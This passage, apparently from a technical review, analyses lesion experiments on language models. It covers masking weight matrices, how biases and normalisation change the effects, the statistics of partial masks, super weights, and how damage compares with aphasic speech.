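The two kinds of attention lesion remain distinct under a full mask. One evens out the attention weights but still leaves an update, while the other deletes the update entirely, so full masks can show whether a layer's contribution depends on selecting particular positions. When Roll and colleagues contrast attention with feed-forward lesions at $s = 1$, they in effect compare the average of the two attention lesions with a single feed-forward lesion.

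### Why biases break the equivalence

The full mask sets $W$ to zero but does not change the bias that some layers add afterwards, so $Wu + b$ becomes $b$ instead of zero.

*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists biases on Query, Key and Value in each layer of Qwen 2.5, a family of models from Alibaba. The Qwen2 code hosted by Hugging Face, which defines the same architecture, has these three biases but none on Output, Gate, Up or Down. In their first models, Qwen's developers removed most other biases but added these three to improve extrapolation, according to *Qwen Technical Report* (2023).

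The effect on full masks follows from the score formula. Qwen 2.5 rotates queries and keys by position, as Llama does, so their product depends on the distance between them. Writing $R_{t-i}$ for the relative rotation, and omitting the constant $\sqrt{d_h}$, the score is

$$\ell_{i,t} \propto (W_Q u_i + b_Q)^\top R_{t-i}\,(W_K u_t + b_K)$$

With $W_Q = 0$, the query at every position is the same constant, $b_Q$. The keys still vary with the text, so the model still attends more to some tokens than to others, but the current token no longer affects which ones. With $W_K = 0$, the keys no longer carry information about the text, so the scores depend on the current token and the distance to each earlier position, but not on the text there. Neither deletion makes the model average evenly over positions.

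With $W_V = 0$, every value equals $b_V$. The attention weights sum to 1, so the weighted sum of the values is also $b_V$, and the layer adds the constant vector $W_O b_V$ at every position. Removing Output still deletes the entire attention update. The feed-forward matrices have no biases, so removing Gate, Up or Down still has the same effect. The seven full masks therefore give five distinct lesions in Qwen 2.5.

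The surviving biases can be large. Shu (2026), in *Shared relations, specific choices*, measured them in Qwen2.5-1.5B on 512 short sentences. In a middle layer, the Query bias was on average 2.17 times as long as the vector that the Query weights produced, so a full mask on those weights removes the smaller part of the query. To produce the same lesion as in Llama, a researcher would also have to zero the bias.

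This complicates the follow-up tests that Roll and colleagues ran on Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They describe their program as masking a component's weight tensor and don't mention its bias. If the biases stayed in place, a Key lesion in these models is a different intervention from one in the smaller models, and a comparison across model sizes partly reflects that difference.

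Biases do not always have this effect. GPT-2 also has biases, but it adds position information to the input instead of rotating queries and keys. When its Key weights are zero, all positions have the same key, so the scores at a given token are equal and the softmax turns them into even attention. Removing GPT-2's Query weights does not even out attention. BERT also has biases and no rotation, so zeroing its Key weights would have been enough to make attention even.

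### How likely the damaged model finds human speech

The evidence so far comes from text that lesioned models generated. Roll and colleagues also used full masks to measure the probability a lesioned model assigns to text produced by people. They took 100 responses of at least ten characters from AphasiaBank, a speech archive, half from people with aphasia and half from controls.

Roll and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B the question the person had answered, followed by the person's response. They recorded the log probability the model gave each token of the response, then averaged over the tokens. A score closer to zero means the text was more likely under the model. They scored all the responses with the intact model, then with either Key or Gate removed from layer 10. By the algebra above, the Key results also hold for Query, and the Gate results for Up and Down. No condition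 deleted the attention update.

| Condition | Controls | People with aphasia | Gap | Standardised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | −11.27 | −12.99 | 1.72 | −0.56 |
| Key removed | −10.58 | −11.99 | 1.41 | −0.52 |
| Gate removed | −8.54 | −9.86 | 1.32 | −0.54 |

Both lesions made the human responses more likely, although damage might be expected to do the opposite. The raw gap between the groups shrank by 18% with Key removed and 23% with Gate removed, but the scores within each group also moved closer together. The standardised gap (Cohen's $d$), which divides the difference between the groups by the spread of scores within them, therefore hardly changed. Roll and colleagues conclude that the lesions do not put aphasic speech at a particular disadvantage, as they might if the damage imitated aphasia.

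They attribute the rise to the lesioned model's predictions becoming more peaked, with more probability on common words such as articles and forms of "to be". The sample outputs fit this explanation, since a Gate lesion can make the model output only "the". But greedy decoding shows only which token is most probable, not by how much. A model that gave "the" a probability of 5% and every other token less would produce the same output.

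The intact scores suggest another possibility. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. A model that assigned every token equal probability would score $-\ln(262{,}000) \approx -12.5$ on any text, assuming natural logarithms. The intact model scored only slightly better than that on control speech and worse on aphasic speech.

These scores are very low for a working model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that removing a few critical weights from OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability, so these values correspond to scores of about −2.6 and −10.8. The undamaged Gemma's scores on the human responses were therefore about as low as the damaged OLMo's score on its test text, although the two models have different vocabularies and were scored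 on different text.

A probable reason is that the intact model is overconfident. An instruction-tuned model gives high probability to fluent, well-formatted replies in its own style, and it can give almost none to the tokens of a hesitation or an abrupt change of subject. Flatter predictions would raise the average score by giving such tokens more probability.

Suppose the intact model gives half the tokens of a response a probability of 0.5 and the other half a probability of $e^{-22}$. The average log-probability is then about −11.3, close to the real score for controls. Mixing 90% of this model's distribution with 10% of a uniform distribution over the vocabulary flattens the predictions. The log-probability of the likely tokens falls slightly, from −0.69 to −0.80, but that of the unlikely tokens rises from −22 to −14.8. The average rises to −7.8, a larger increase than the one that followed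 the Gate lesion.

Partial flattening can explain the results, but complete flattening cannot, because it would have lowered the control score to −12.5. Partial flattening also fits the slightly larger gains for aphasic speech, which started lower than control speech. Aphasic speech gained 1.00 and control speech 0.69 with Key removed, and they gained 3.13 and 2.73 with Gate removed. This is not decisive, since any lesion that made the model less sensitive to context might bring the scores closer together.

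The two explanations also overlap. A lesioned model that predicted words by their general frequency, regardless of context, would give more probability to "the" and "is", as Roll and colleagues propose, but its predictions could still be flatter than those of a confident chat model. Roll and colleagues do not report the entropy of the predictions, a standard measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability. A fall in entropy after the lesions would support their account of a more peaked distribution, and a rise would support flattening. A separate comparison of the gains for common and rare words would show whether function words account for most of the improvement.

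## Partial masks: what the mask rate does to a matrix's output

The effect of a partial mask depends on the random draw, so no formula gives it exactly, but basic probability gives its average and how much it varies between draws. The calculation starts with one entry of a matrix's output.

### The mean and variance of one entry

Each output entry is a weighted sum of the inputs, $y = \sum_j w_j x_j$. Write $t_j = w_j x_j$ for each term of the sum. A mask multiplies each term by its own independent $M_j$, with mean $1-s$ and variance $s(1-s)$, so the masked entry $\tilde y = \sum_j M_j t_j$ has

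$$E[\tilde y] = (1-s)\,y, \qquad \text{Var}(\tilde y) = s(1-s)\sum_j t_j^2$$

For example, an entry with the four terms 3, −1, 2 and −1 has an intact output of 3, and the squares of its terms add up to 15. At $s = 0.5$ the mean is 1.5 and the variance is $0.25 \times 15 = 3.75$, so the standard deviation is about 1.94. The 16 possible masks produce every whole number from −2 to 5. Only two of them leave the output at 3, and three make it negative.

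The mean depends on the sum of the terms, while the variance depends on the sum of their squares. Noise therefore matters most where large terms cancel. A query entry in Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 terms. If every term were 1, the intact entry would be 2,048, and masking half the weights would give a mean of 1,024 with a standard deviation of 23, about 2% of the mean. If the terms were 1 and −1 at random, the intact entry would typically have a magnitude of about 45. Masking would reduce that to about 23 on average, with the same standard deviation, so the noise would be as large as the remaining signal.

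### Shrinkage and change of direction

The next layer reads a whole vector, so the more useful question is what happens to the vector's length and direction. Let $t_{ij}$ be the term that input $j$ contributes to output entry $i$. The masked vector is the sum of a shortened copy of the intact one and a noise vector $e$:

$$\tilde y = (1-s)\,y + e, \qquad E\,\|e\|^2 = s(1-s)\sum_{i,j} t_{ij}^2$$

Every row of the matrix has its own mask entries, so the noise in one output entry is independent of the noise in the others. In a vector with many entries, $e$ is therefore nearly at right angles to $y$. The cosine between the masked and intact vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is then

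$$\cos(\tilde y, y) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-s}{(1-s) + s\rho}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sum_{i,j} t_{ij}^2}{\|y\|^2}$$

The ratio $\rho$ measures how much the terms cancel. If they are uncorrelated, the products of different terms add up to about zero over the whole vector, so $\rho = 1$ and the cosine is simply $\sqrt{1-s}$. The table gives the results for this case, with lengths as fractions of the intact vector's length:

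| Mask rate | Part along the intact output | Noise at right angles | Total length | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 30° |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 60° |

A partial mask shortens the output vector and rotates it. The noise is no larger at a mask rate of 0.75 than at 0.25, but the output rotates twice as far because less of the signal is left.

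With 2,048 output entries, the cosine varies by only about 0.01 between draws. Different masks at the same rate therefore produce about equally large errors, but in different directions. At $s = 0.5$, two independent masks each turn the output by 45°, but the two masked outputs are about 60° apart because the cosine between them is $1-s$.

The figures in the table assume that $\rho$ is 1 and that no small group of terms dominates the sums. At $s = 0.5$, the cosine rises to 0.95 if $\rho = 0.1$ and falls to 0.30 if $\rho = 10$. A random matrix has a $\rho$ of about 1. A trained matrix probably has a lower $\rho$ for the inputs it responds to most strongly, because the terms then reinforce each other. A researcher can compute $\rho$ for every matrix from one run of the intact model, before drawing any masks.

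### What normalisation cancels

A norm cancels shrinkage only if it acts on the masked matrix's output before the layer adds that output to anything else. Llama 3.2 has no such norm. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) points out that in a Llama-style block, RMSNorm acts on the residual stream and the position encoding only rotates queries and keys, so neither cancels a change of scale inside the block. The next block normalises the stream, but only after the layer has added the shrunken update to it, so that norm rescales the total without restoring the update's share.

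The norms on queries, keys and block outputs in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 change the result for every component:

| Masked matrix | Shrinkage in Llama 3.2 | Shrinkage in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Query or Key | Makes attention scores smaller | The norm on queries and keys cancels it |
| Value or Output | Makes the attention update smaller | The norm on the attention output cancels it |
| Up or Down | Makes the feed-forward update smaller | The norm on the feed-forward output cancels it |
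| Gate | Makes the feed-forward update smaller and distorts it | The norm on the feed-forward output cancels part of it |

The steps between Value or Up and the next norm only multiply and add, so halving either matrix's output also halves its block's output.

The cancellation is almost exact. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the normalised result depends on the vector's length only through the small constant $\epsilon$, and that this dependence fades quickly as the vector grows. If the entries have a typical size of 1 and $\epsilon$ is one millionth, halving the vector changes the normalised result by less than 0.0002%.

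Unlike the other family, OLMo 2 uses a single scale for the whole query, so it preserves differences in how much masking shrinks each head. A head whose terms reinforce each other shrinks almost to $1-s$ of its length, while a head with uncorrelated terms shrinks only to $\sqrt{1-s}$. A separate norm for each head would remove this difference.

An output norm cancels the shrinkage but not the damage, because it enlarges the noise along with the signal. At $s = 0.75$, it doubles both the part of the update that points in the right direction, from 0.25 to 0.50 of the intact length, and the noise, from 0.43 to 0.87. The restored update is slightly further from the intact one than the shortened update was. Output norms are therefore no reason to expect Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 to withstand partial masks better than Llama 3.2.

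### Flatter attention

For Query and Key, shrinkage has a specific effect. An attention score is proportional to the dot product of a query and a key, so masking either matrix multiplies the average score by $1-s$. The softmax depends on differences between scores, and these shrink by the same factor:

$$\frac{\alpha_a}{\alpha_b} = e^{\ell_a - \ell_b} \quad\longrightarrow\quad e^{(1-s)(\ell_a - \ell_b)}$$

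Tao and colleagues describe the length of a query as an inverse temperature. Temperature divides all the scores before the softmax, and a higher temperature makes the attention weights more even. Without a norm on queries and keys, mask rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 act on average like temperatures of 1.33, 2 and 4.

A norm on queries and keys weakens this flattening but cannot remove it. It restores the query's length, but the query still points in a different direction and so matches its preferred keys less well. If the terms are uncorrelated, the average score falls to $\sqrt{1-s}$ of its intact value instead of $1-s$. The table shows the weight on the preferred of two positions when the intact scores differ by 4, leaving out the noise and the norm's trained gains:

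| Mask rate | Weight without the norm | Weight with the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 95% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 94% |
| 0.75 | 73% | 88% |

The noise also shifts each score, but only through its component along the key. Suppose a Llama query of 64 numbers makes an angle of 60° with the higher-scoring key and 90° with the other, and the noise is spread evenly over the query's entries. At $s = 0.5$, the difference of 4 between the scores becomes 2 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The head would still nearly always give more attention to the same position, but usually by a smaller margin. With smaller differences, the noise could reverse the order.

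*Gemma 2* (2024) describes a model that normalises the input and output of each block, as Gemma 3 does, but puts a soft cap on attention scores. The model replaces a score $\ell$ with $50\tanh(\ell/50)$, which limits very large scores and hardly changes small ones. A score of 10 becomes 9.87, and a score of 5 becomes 4.98. The cap therefore does not have the same effect as normalising queries and keys, and a mask that halves the scores would flatten attention in Gemma 2 almost as much as in Llama.

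Masking Key can also disturb differences between tokens. A key's length scales the scores its token receives from every later query, and a mask changes some keys' lengths more than others because $\rho$ depends on the input. In models without norms on queries and keys, these lengths carry information. Tao and colleagues showed this in 190-million-parameter language models by swapping key lengths between texts at the same position while keeping the keys' directions fixed. The swap raised the average loss (the negative log-probability of the correct next token) by 0.188 in a model without the norms and by only 0.00012 in a model with them. If the result extends to larger models, a Key mask removes information in Llama 3.2 that Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 do not store in key lengths.

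### Why Gate breaks the mean rule

When the masked matrix is Value, Output, Up or Down, the mean rule holds for the block's whole output before any norm. Averaged over many draws, that output is exactly $1-s$ times the intact one. The rule fails for Query and Key because of the softmax, and for Gate because the model applies a nonlinear function to Gate's output before using it.

For example, if the four terms 3, −1, 2 and −1 feed a Gate entry, the intact value is their sum, 3, and the intact multiplier is $\text{SiLU}(3) = 2.86$. Under the mean rule, the average multiplier at $s = 0.5$ would be half that, 1.43. Applying SiLU to the average input of 1.5 gives 1.23. The true average over the 16 masks is 1.58, higher than both, because SiLU curves upwards near zero and large positive outcomes outweigh the negative ones.

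The effect is more serious for a gate that should be nearly closed. With all four signs reversed, the intact input is −3 and the multiplier is only −0.14, so the layer almost suppresses the matching entry of Up. The average multiplier under the 16 masks is +0.08, but individual masks give values from −0.27 to 1.76. Three of the 16 open the gate, with multipliers of 0.73 or 1.76, and let through an entry that the intact model nearly blocks. A mask on Up cannot do this, because the gate still multiplies Up's output by −0.14.

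This is a mechanical reason why partial masks on Gate and Up can have different effects, even though full masks on either have the same effect. An output norm does not help much, because it rescales the whole update by one number and can't close individual gates again.

### The arithmetic of rescaling

Roll and colleagues leave the surviving weights at their trained size. Dropout's rescaling would divide them by $1-s$, which changes the mean and variance of an entry to

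$$E\!\left[\frac{\tilde y}{1-s}\right] = y, \qquad \text{Var}\!\left(\frac{\tilde y}{1-s}\right) = \frac{s}{1-s}\sum_j t_j^2$$

In the four-term example at $s = 0.5$, rescaling returns the mean to 3 and doubles the standard deviation to 3.87. At $s = 0.75$, the rescaled mean is still 3, but rescaling raises the standard deviation from 1.7 to 6.7.

Rescaling multiplies the whole output by one number, so it leaves the direction unchanged. It doesn't restore the length either. With uncorrelated terms, the rescaled vector is $1/\sqrt{1-s}$ times as long as the intact one, which at $s = 0.75$ is twice as long. Dividing by $\sqrt{1-s}$ instead would restore the original length. The table shows how far each version lies from the intact output, again as a fraction of the intact length:

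| Mask rate | No rescaling | Original length restored | Divided by $1-s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.73 |

If the terms are uncorrelated, leaving the surviving ones unscaled gives a smaller error than multiplying them by any other constant. Dropout rescales them despite the larger error because training averages over many masks, which makes an unbiased average valuable. A lesion experiment uses a single mask, so rescaling would add noise that is not averaged out.

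The norms in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 would cancel the rescaling factor for every component except Gate, just as they cancel the shrinkage. Comparing the same masks with and without rescaling would therefore reveal little in those models, but it would be informative in Llama 3.2.

### The equivalent amount of Gaussian noise

Rescaling also makes it possible to compare masks with random noise. If a researcher multiplies each weight by $1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, an output entry keeps its mean $y$ and has variance $\sigma^2 \sum_j t_j^2$. This matches a rescaled mask when

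$$\sigma^2 = \frac{s}{1-s}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s = \frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}$$

A mask rate of 0.5 corresponds to $\sigma = 1$, and a rate of 0.75 to $\sigma \approx 1.73$. The picture-naming study by Yang and colleagues used noise levels from 1.1 to 2.0, which correspond to mask rates of about 0.55 to 0.80.

These rates apply only to the weights that received noise. Yang and colleagues often altered only some of a layer's units, but in all seven matrices at once, so no single mask rate describes their lesions. Masking and noise also match only in the mean and variance of an output. When many terms of similar size contribute, the outputs have nearly the same bell-shaped distribution under either method. When one term dominates, a mask either keeps it or deletes it, while noise can also double it or reverse its sign.

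An unrescaled mask also shrinks the output. Vicuna, the version of Llama that LLaVA 1.6 uses as its language model, has no output norms to cancel this.

Masks and multiplicative noise share a useful property, in that their effects do not depend on how a network divides a term's size between its factors. For example, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) omits the norm's trained gains from its description of Llama, because each gain can be merged into the weight matrix that follows. Multiplying Query by a constant and dividing Key by it also leaves the model's function unchanged. Masks and multiplicative noise do the same damage to the network before and after such rescaling. Adding noise of a fixed size to each weight would instead do more damage to whichever matrix had the smaller weights.

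### When single weights are indispensable

The cosine formula fails when one term is much larger than the rest. Suppose one term is 100 and a hundred others, each 1 or −1, add up to zero. At $s = 0.5$, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is also about 50. But the output is near 100 if the large term survives and near 0 if it does not, so no draw comes close to the mean.

Trained language models contain weights like this. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight to zero in Llama-7B, a model with about seven billion. They compared the result with the removal of 7,000 other weights, the largest in the model apart from that one:

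| Weights removed | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| One super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| The 7,000 largest others | 69.2% | 6.1 |

Yu and colleagues call such a weight a super weight. Every one they found was in a Down matrix, usually in an early layer. In Llama-7B, Gate and Up together produce an unusually large entry in Down's input, and the super weight amplifies it into an enormous entry in the residual stream. Later layers carry this entry forward at the same size, whatever the prompt. Restoring the entry by hand after removing the weight recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

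Removing the super weight shifts the predictions towards common function words. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. A model can therefore favour function words and be much less confident at the same time. This result resembles the strings of "the" that Roll and colleagues got from some Gate lesions, but it doesn't show that those lesions worked by disabling a super weight.

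If a model depends on $k$ weights in the masked matrix, the probability that a mask spares all of them is $(1-s)^k$. The examples come from the locations that Yu and colleagues published:

| Indispensable weights in one matrix | Example | $s = 0.25$ | $s = 0.5$ | $s = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Llama-7B, layer 2 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | OLMo-1B, layer 1 | 56% | 25% | 6% |
| 3 | Phi-3-mini, layer 2 | 42% | 13% | 2% |

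Even at a mask rate of 0.25, about one mask in four would delete the super weight that Llama-7B needs to produce normal text. If a mask keeps that weight, the output may still not be normal, because the mask deletes many other weights. The table doesn't show what happens when a mask deletes only one of a model's two or three super weights. For OLMo-1B and Phi-3-mini, the published tests removed all the listed super weights together.

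Masking Gate and Up can also affect a super weight by changing the input it amplifies. This effect should depend less on chance. Thousands of terms in each matrix contribute to that input, so a partial mask would usually weaken it rather than delete it.

### How common such weights are

Later work confirms that these weights exist but leaves open how many models have them. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* reports a collapse in all five models where the researchers zeroed weights at the locations attributed to Yu and colleagues. In one of them, Llama 3 8B, removing three weights raised the perplexity beyond measurement. In five other models, the researchers zeroed the two largest weights they found in Down, and the perplexity hardly changed. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, it stayed at 11.96.

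That negative result is weak evidence about whether Llama 3.2 1B has super weights, because a weight's size is a poor indicator of whether it is one. The super weight of Llama-7B is not its largest weight, and Yu and colleagues found it by looking for extreme values in both the input and the output of Down. Neither study included that search on Llama 3.2 1B, and neither covered OLMo 2 or Gemma 3. The OLMo-1B in the table is an earlier model than the OLMo 2 that Roll and colleagues lesioned.

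In the earlier OLMo-1B, the same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples tested. A fixed mask that removed a critical weight would therefore probably damage the answers to every prompt. The damage might be less visible in multiple-choice tests than in generated text, because the right option can remain the most probable of those offered even when the model can no longer write a sentence. Removing two super weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024 but lowered its accuracy on four-option science questions only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

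In mixture-of-experts models, which distribute tokens among alternative feed-forward blocks, *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies a very small number of pivotal experts. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for single critical weights in several such models. All of them had suspicious spikes, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when he removed the candidate weights. Its three super weights were in the three experts that the earlier paper had identified. Wesel suggests that the way Qwen3-MoE balances work between experts makes them more specialised, though he did not test this.

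*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast from deleting a whole position in the residual stream rather than a single weight. Deleting the most active position in LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right, turned every answer into a repeating loop. The same deletion in Llama 3.1 8B only slightly reduced its accuracy on mathematics problems, because no single position dominated in that model.

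Researchers doing a lesion study can deal with this by searching the intact model for super weights before masking it. If they find one, they can draw a mask as usual and run the model twice, once with that weight kept and once with it deleted. The difference between the two runs is the effect of deleting that weight, given the same damage everywhere else.

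## Mask rate and measured damage

The formulas for partial masks give the error in one matrix's output. The effect of that error on the model's text depends on the computations that follow, so only experiments can relate mask rate to behaviour.

### Symptoms at successive mask rates

Roll and colleagues summarise each lesion condition as a symptom profile, the list of 21 rates at which its answers show each symptom. They measure how far apart two profiles $a$ and $b$ are with a Euclidean distance, in percentage points:

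$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{21}(a_k-b_k)^2}$$

The median shift between adjacent mask rates is 3.68 points. A shift of that size would result if every symptom rate changed by 0.8 points, or if one changed by 3.68 points and the others stayed the same. It is about as large as the average difference between attention and feed-forward lesions (3.73 points). The median cannot show whether damage rises evenly as the mask rate goes from 0 to 1 or mostly in one step.

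One reason for the small steps is that the intact models already show many of the symptoms. The table gives the average rate per symptom for the prompts that ask for connected text:

| Symptom category | Intact models | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| Syntactic | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Fluency | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Phonological | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Repetition, stock phrases, off-topic answers | 32.3% | 33.4% |

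Even undamaged small models often repeat themselves and drift off topic under greedy decoding. Lesions raised the most common category by only about one point on average across all layers, components and mask rates. Some lesions have a much larger effect, so many others must have almost none.

Symptom rates also become unreliable when damage is nearly total. With Gate masked in layers 0 to 12 of Gemma 3, the punctuation-only answers at a rate of 1 showed symptoms less often than the longer answers at 0.75. With Key masked in the same layers, raising the rate from 0.75 to 1 cut the average answer from 18.2 words to 2.9, but the share of answers with any symptom rose only from 70% to 80%. A second scoring model, Gemma 4 E2B, checked the full-mask answers for ten of the symptoms and found at least one symptom in 20% of them. It found the same share in the intact model's answers, which averaged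 27.4 words.

### A dose-response curve for picture naming

The picture-naming study by Yang and colleagues sampled damage much more finely. They damaged the 40-layer language model in LLaVA 1.6 and left its image encoder intact. Each lesion applied noise to one layer, with ten settings for the share of altered units (10% to 100%) and ten for the noise level (1.1 to 2.0). They ran each of the $40 \times 10 \times 10 = 4{,}000$ conditions with 50 random seeds, which produced 200,000 damaged models.

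The model took the Philadelphia Naming Test, a clinical test with 175 pictures, and had to name each picture in one word. The intact model named 158 correctly. Yang and colleagues used only those 158, so that any error under damage would come from the lesion, and scaled the counts back up to 175. A trained classifier sorted the answers into correct, no response, and five kinds of error: words related to the right answer in meaning ("corn" for peas), in sound, or in both, unrelated words, and invented words. Its labels matched expert labels on 89% of answers.

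Yang and colleagues multiplied the noise level by the share of altered units to get a severity score from 0.11 to 2. Correct answers fell steadily from 96.5% at the lowest severity to 0.6% at the highest, dropping through 50% at 0.73. Invented words first outnumbered correct answers at 1.21.

Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on a share $p$ of a matrix's inputs adds an error with variance roughly proportional to $p\sigma^2$, so settings with the same score, $p\sigma$, can add different amounts of error. Noise of 1.2 on half the units and noise of 2.0 on 30% of them both score 0.6, but the second adds about two thirds more error variance. With 80% of the units altered, accuracy fell faster as noise increased than with 50%, and fewer intermediate kinds of error appeared.

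The study gives two conflicting accounts of the most severe damage. In one, missing responses dominate at the highest severities, while in the other they peak at intermediate severities and are then replaced by invented words. This leaves the order of the last stages uncertain, but not the fall in correct answers.

Yang and colleagues describe the decline as gradual rather than abrupt, but their curve is an average over 40 layers and 50 seeds. That average would fall gradually even if each damaged model named either every picture or none, provided the mask rate at which it failed differed between layers and seeds.

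A follow-up, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients — and Where They Don't* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence by plotting nearly 200,000 damaged models individually, according to the shape of their output probabilities. The points formed a continuous cloud, so partly damaged states do exist in single models. Spectral flatness, one of the measures, is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly. It averaged 0.27 for correct answers, 0.39 for errors related in meaning and 0.83 for one class of invented words. The plot does not show whether a single model passes smoothly through these states as its damage increases. Testing this would require fixing one random pattern of noise and scaling it up step by step.

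### The same lesion at different depths

In the picture-naming study, models with a lesion in layer 0 named 20.2% of the pictures correctly, compared with 71.9% for layer 39, averaged over all noise levels and shares of units damaged. Damage to the first ten layers quickly led to invented words or no response. With damage to the last ten layers, models shifted more gradually from correct answers to words related in meaning, and then to invented words.

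Roll and colleagues found a similar gradient in text-only models. At mask rates of 0.75 and 1, lesions more than about 70% of the way through a model (the last five of Llama's 16 layers and the last eight of Gemma's 26) had almost no effect on symptoms. A likely reason is that an error in the residual stream affects the updates computed by all later layers, and few layers follow a late lesion.

Late layers still matter, however, as lesions in LLaVA's last layer eliminated more than a quarter of the correct answers. Those lesions altered all seven matrices at once, whereas Roll and colleagues masked one. The tasks also differ in how readily they reveal damage. Each picture has one correct name, but a damaged model asked about its first job can answer in different words from the intact model without showing any symptom.

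The damage from masking one component at a fixed rate can depend heavily on the layer. Roll and colleagues masked 75% of the Key, Gate or Up weights in layer 7, 18 or 28 of a larger model, Qwen 2.5 3B, and tested it on 70 items about syntax and meaning. Masking Gate in layer 7 lowered accuracy by 52.5 percentage points on syntax and 30 points on meaning. Averaged over the three layers, the losses from masking Gate were 17.5 and 10 points. These averages are exactly a third of the layer 7 losses, so masking Gate in layers 18 and 28 had no net effect on accuracy.

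Key and Up masks left accuracy near its starting level. A partial Gate mask can open gates that should be nearly closed, which might explain why masking Gate lowered accuracy more than masking Up, but the experiment did not test this. An unusual random mask in layer 7 could also have caused the loss.

### The same rate on different components

The same mask rate also changes a model's hidden states (the vectors in the residual stream) by different amounts, depending on which component is masked. Roll and colleagues measured how far feed-forward and Key lesions moved these states from those of the intact model. The peak change from feed-forward lesions was about ten times as large as that from Key lesions in Qwen 2.5 3B, and about twice as large in Gemma 3 1B. Centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, averaged 0.933 after feed-forward lesions and 0.976 after Key lesions.

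Key's small size may explain part of this. The kind of damage also differs, because masking all of Key still leaves an attention update, while masking all of Gate removes the feed-forward update.

The difference in symptoms was much smaller. In the main experiment, 59.4% of answers had at least one symptom after feed-forward lesions, and 56.8% did after attention lesions. The internal measurements come from small tests that compared feed-forward lesions only with Key lesions, so the two comparisons cover different sets of lesions. Still, the results are a reason not to infer the size of an internal disturbance from the number of symptoms.

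### Larger models need larger lesions

In Qwen 2.5 7B, masking a component in a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. A separate 20-item test found no loss of accuracy with 75% masks on Key, Gate or Up in a middle layer. Symptoms appeared when Roll and colleagues masked several layers at once. At a mask rate of 0.25, Gate masks led to repetition loops in 41% of answers, compared with 2% for Key masks. Results with Key masks stayed near their starting level until the mask rate reached 0.75.

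The damage depends on the number of masked layers as well as the mask rate. Even at a rate of 0.25, each masked layer adds its own error to the residual stream, and later masked layers receive input that earlier errors have already disturbed.

Layer count alone doesn't explain the larger model's resistance, since Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 layers and Gemma 3 1B, in which single-layer lesions do cause symptoms, has 26. Larger models may have more redundancy within each layer or compensate better in later ones. But Roll and colleagues compared Qwen with 1B models from other families, so differences in design and training could also contribute. Qwen's Key bias could also protect it if the mask leaves the bias in place. The symptom test at 7B covered only 12 conditions. Testing several sizes from one family, with the same masks and prompts, would better isolate the effect of size.

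### Dropout in 19 small models

Caiado and Hahsler applied dropout to every layer at once, with new masks on each pass. Their 19 models had these average accuracies:

| Dropout in attention | Dropout in feed-forward blocks | Factual recall | Common-sense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80.4% | 50.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 79.2% | 49.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 58.8% | 47.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 53.8% | 49.4% |
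| 0.6 | 0.6 | 53.3% | 49.7% |

Caiado and Hahsler conclude that dropout harms memory much more than reasoning, and suggest that reasoning uses more redundant pathways. The table does not support this. Each item had two possible answers, and the two were equally common, so guessing would score 50%. The models averaged 50.8% on reasoning before any dropout, which left them almost nothing to lose. (The paper's conclusion also gives average losses of 8.7 points for memory and 2.3 for reasoning, while its table shows 27.1 and 1.1.)

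The recall results are more useful. Accuracy hardly changed at a dropout rate of 0.1 and fell nearly to chance at 0.6, so most of the loss occurred between those rates. High dropout in the feed-forward blocks lowered recall slightly more than high dropout in attention did. Adding high attention dropout to high feed-forward dropout lowered recall by only another 0.5 points, but recall was already close to chance, so this doesn't mean that attention dropout is harmless.

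The same rate affected some models much more than others. At 0.1, a RoBERTa model already trained for question answering fell from 73.5% to 49.7% overall, while the average loss across all 19 models was only 1.4 points. The five largest losses add up to 59.5 points, more than twice the net loss for all 19 models, so the other 14 must have gained 2.3 points on average. Randomly deleting activations should not help that much, so something else probably differed between the conditions, perhaps because the models were fine-tuned separately for each one. One model's accuracy also varied between passes when dropout was supposedly off.

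### Recovering the dose from the errors

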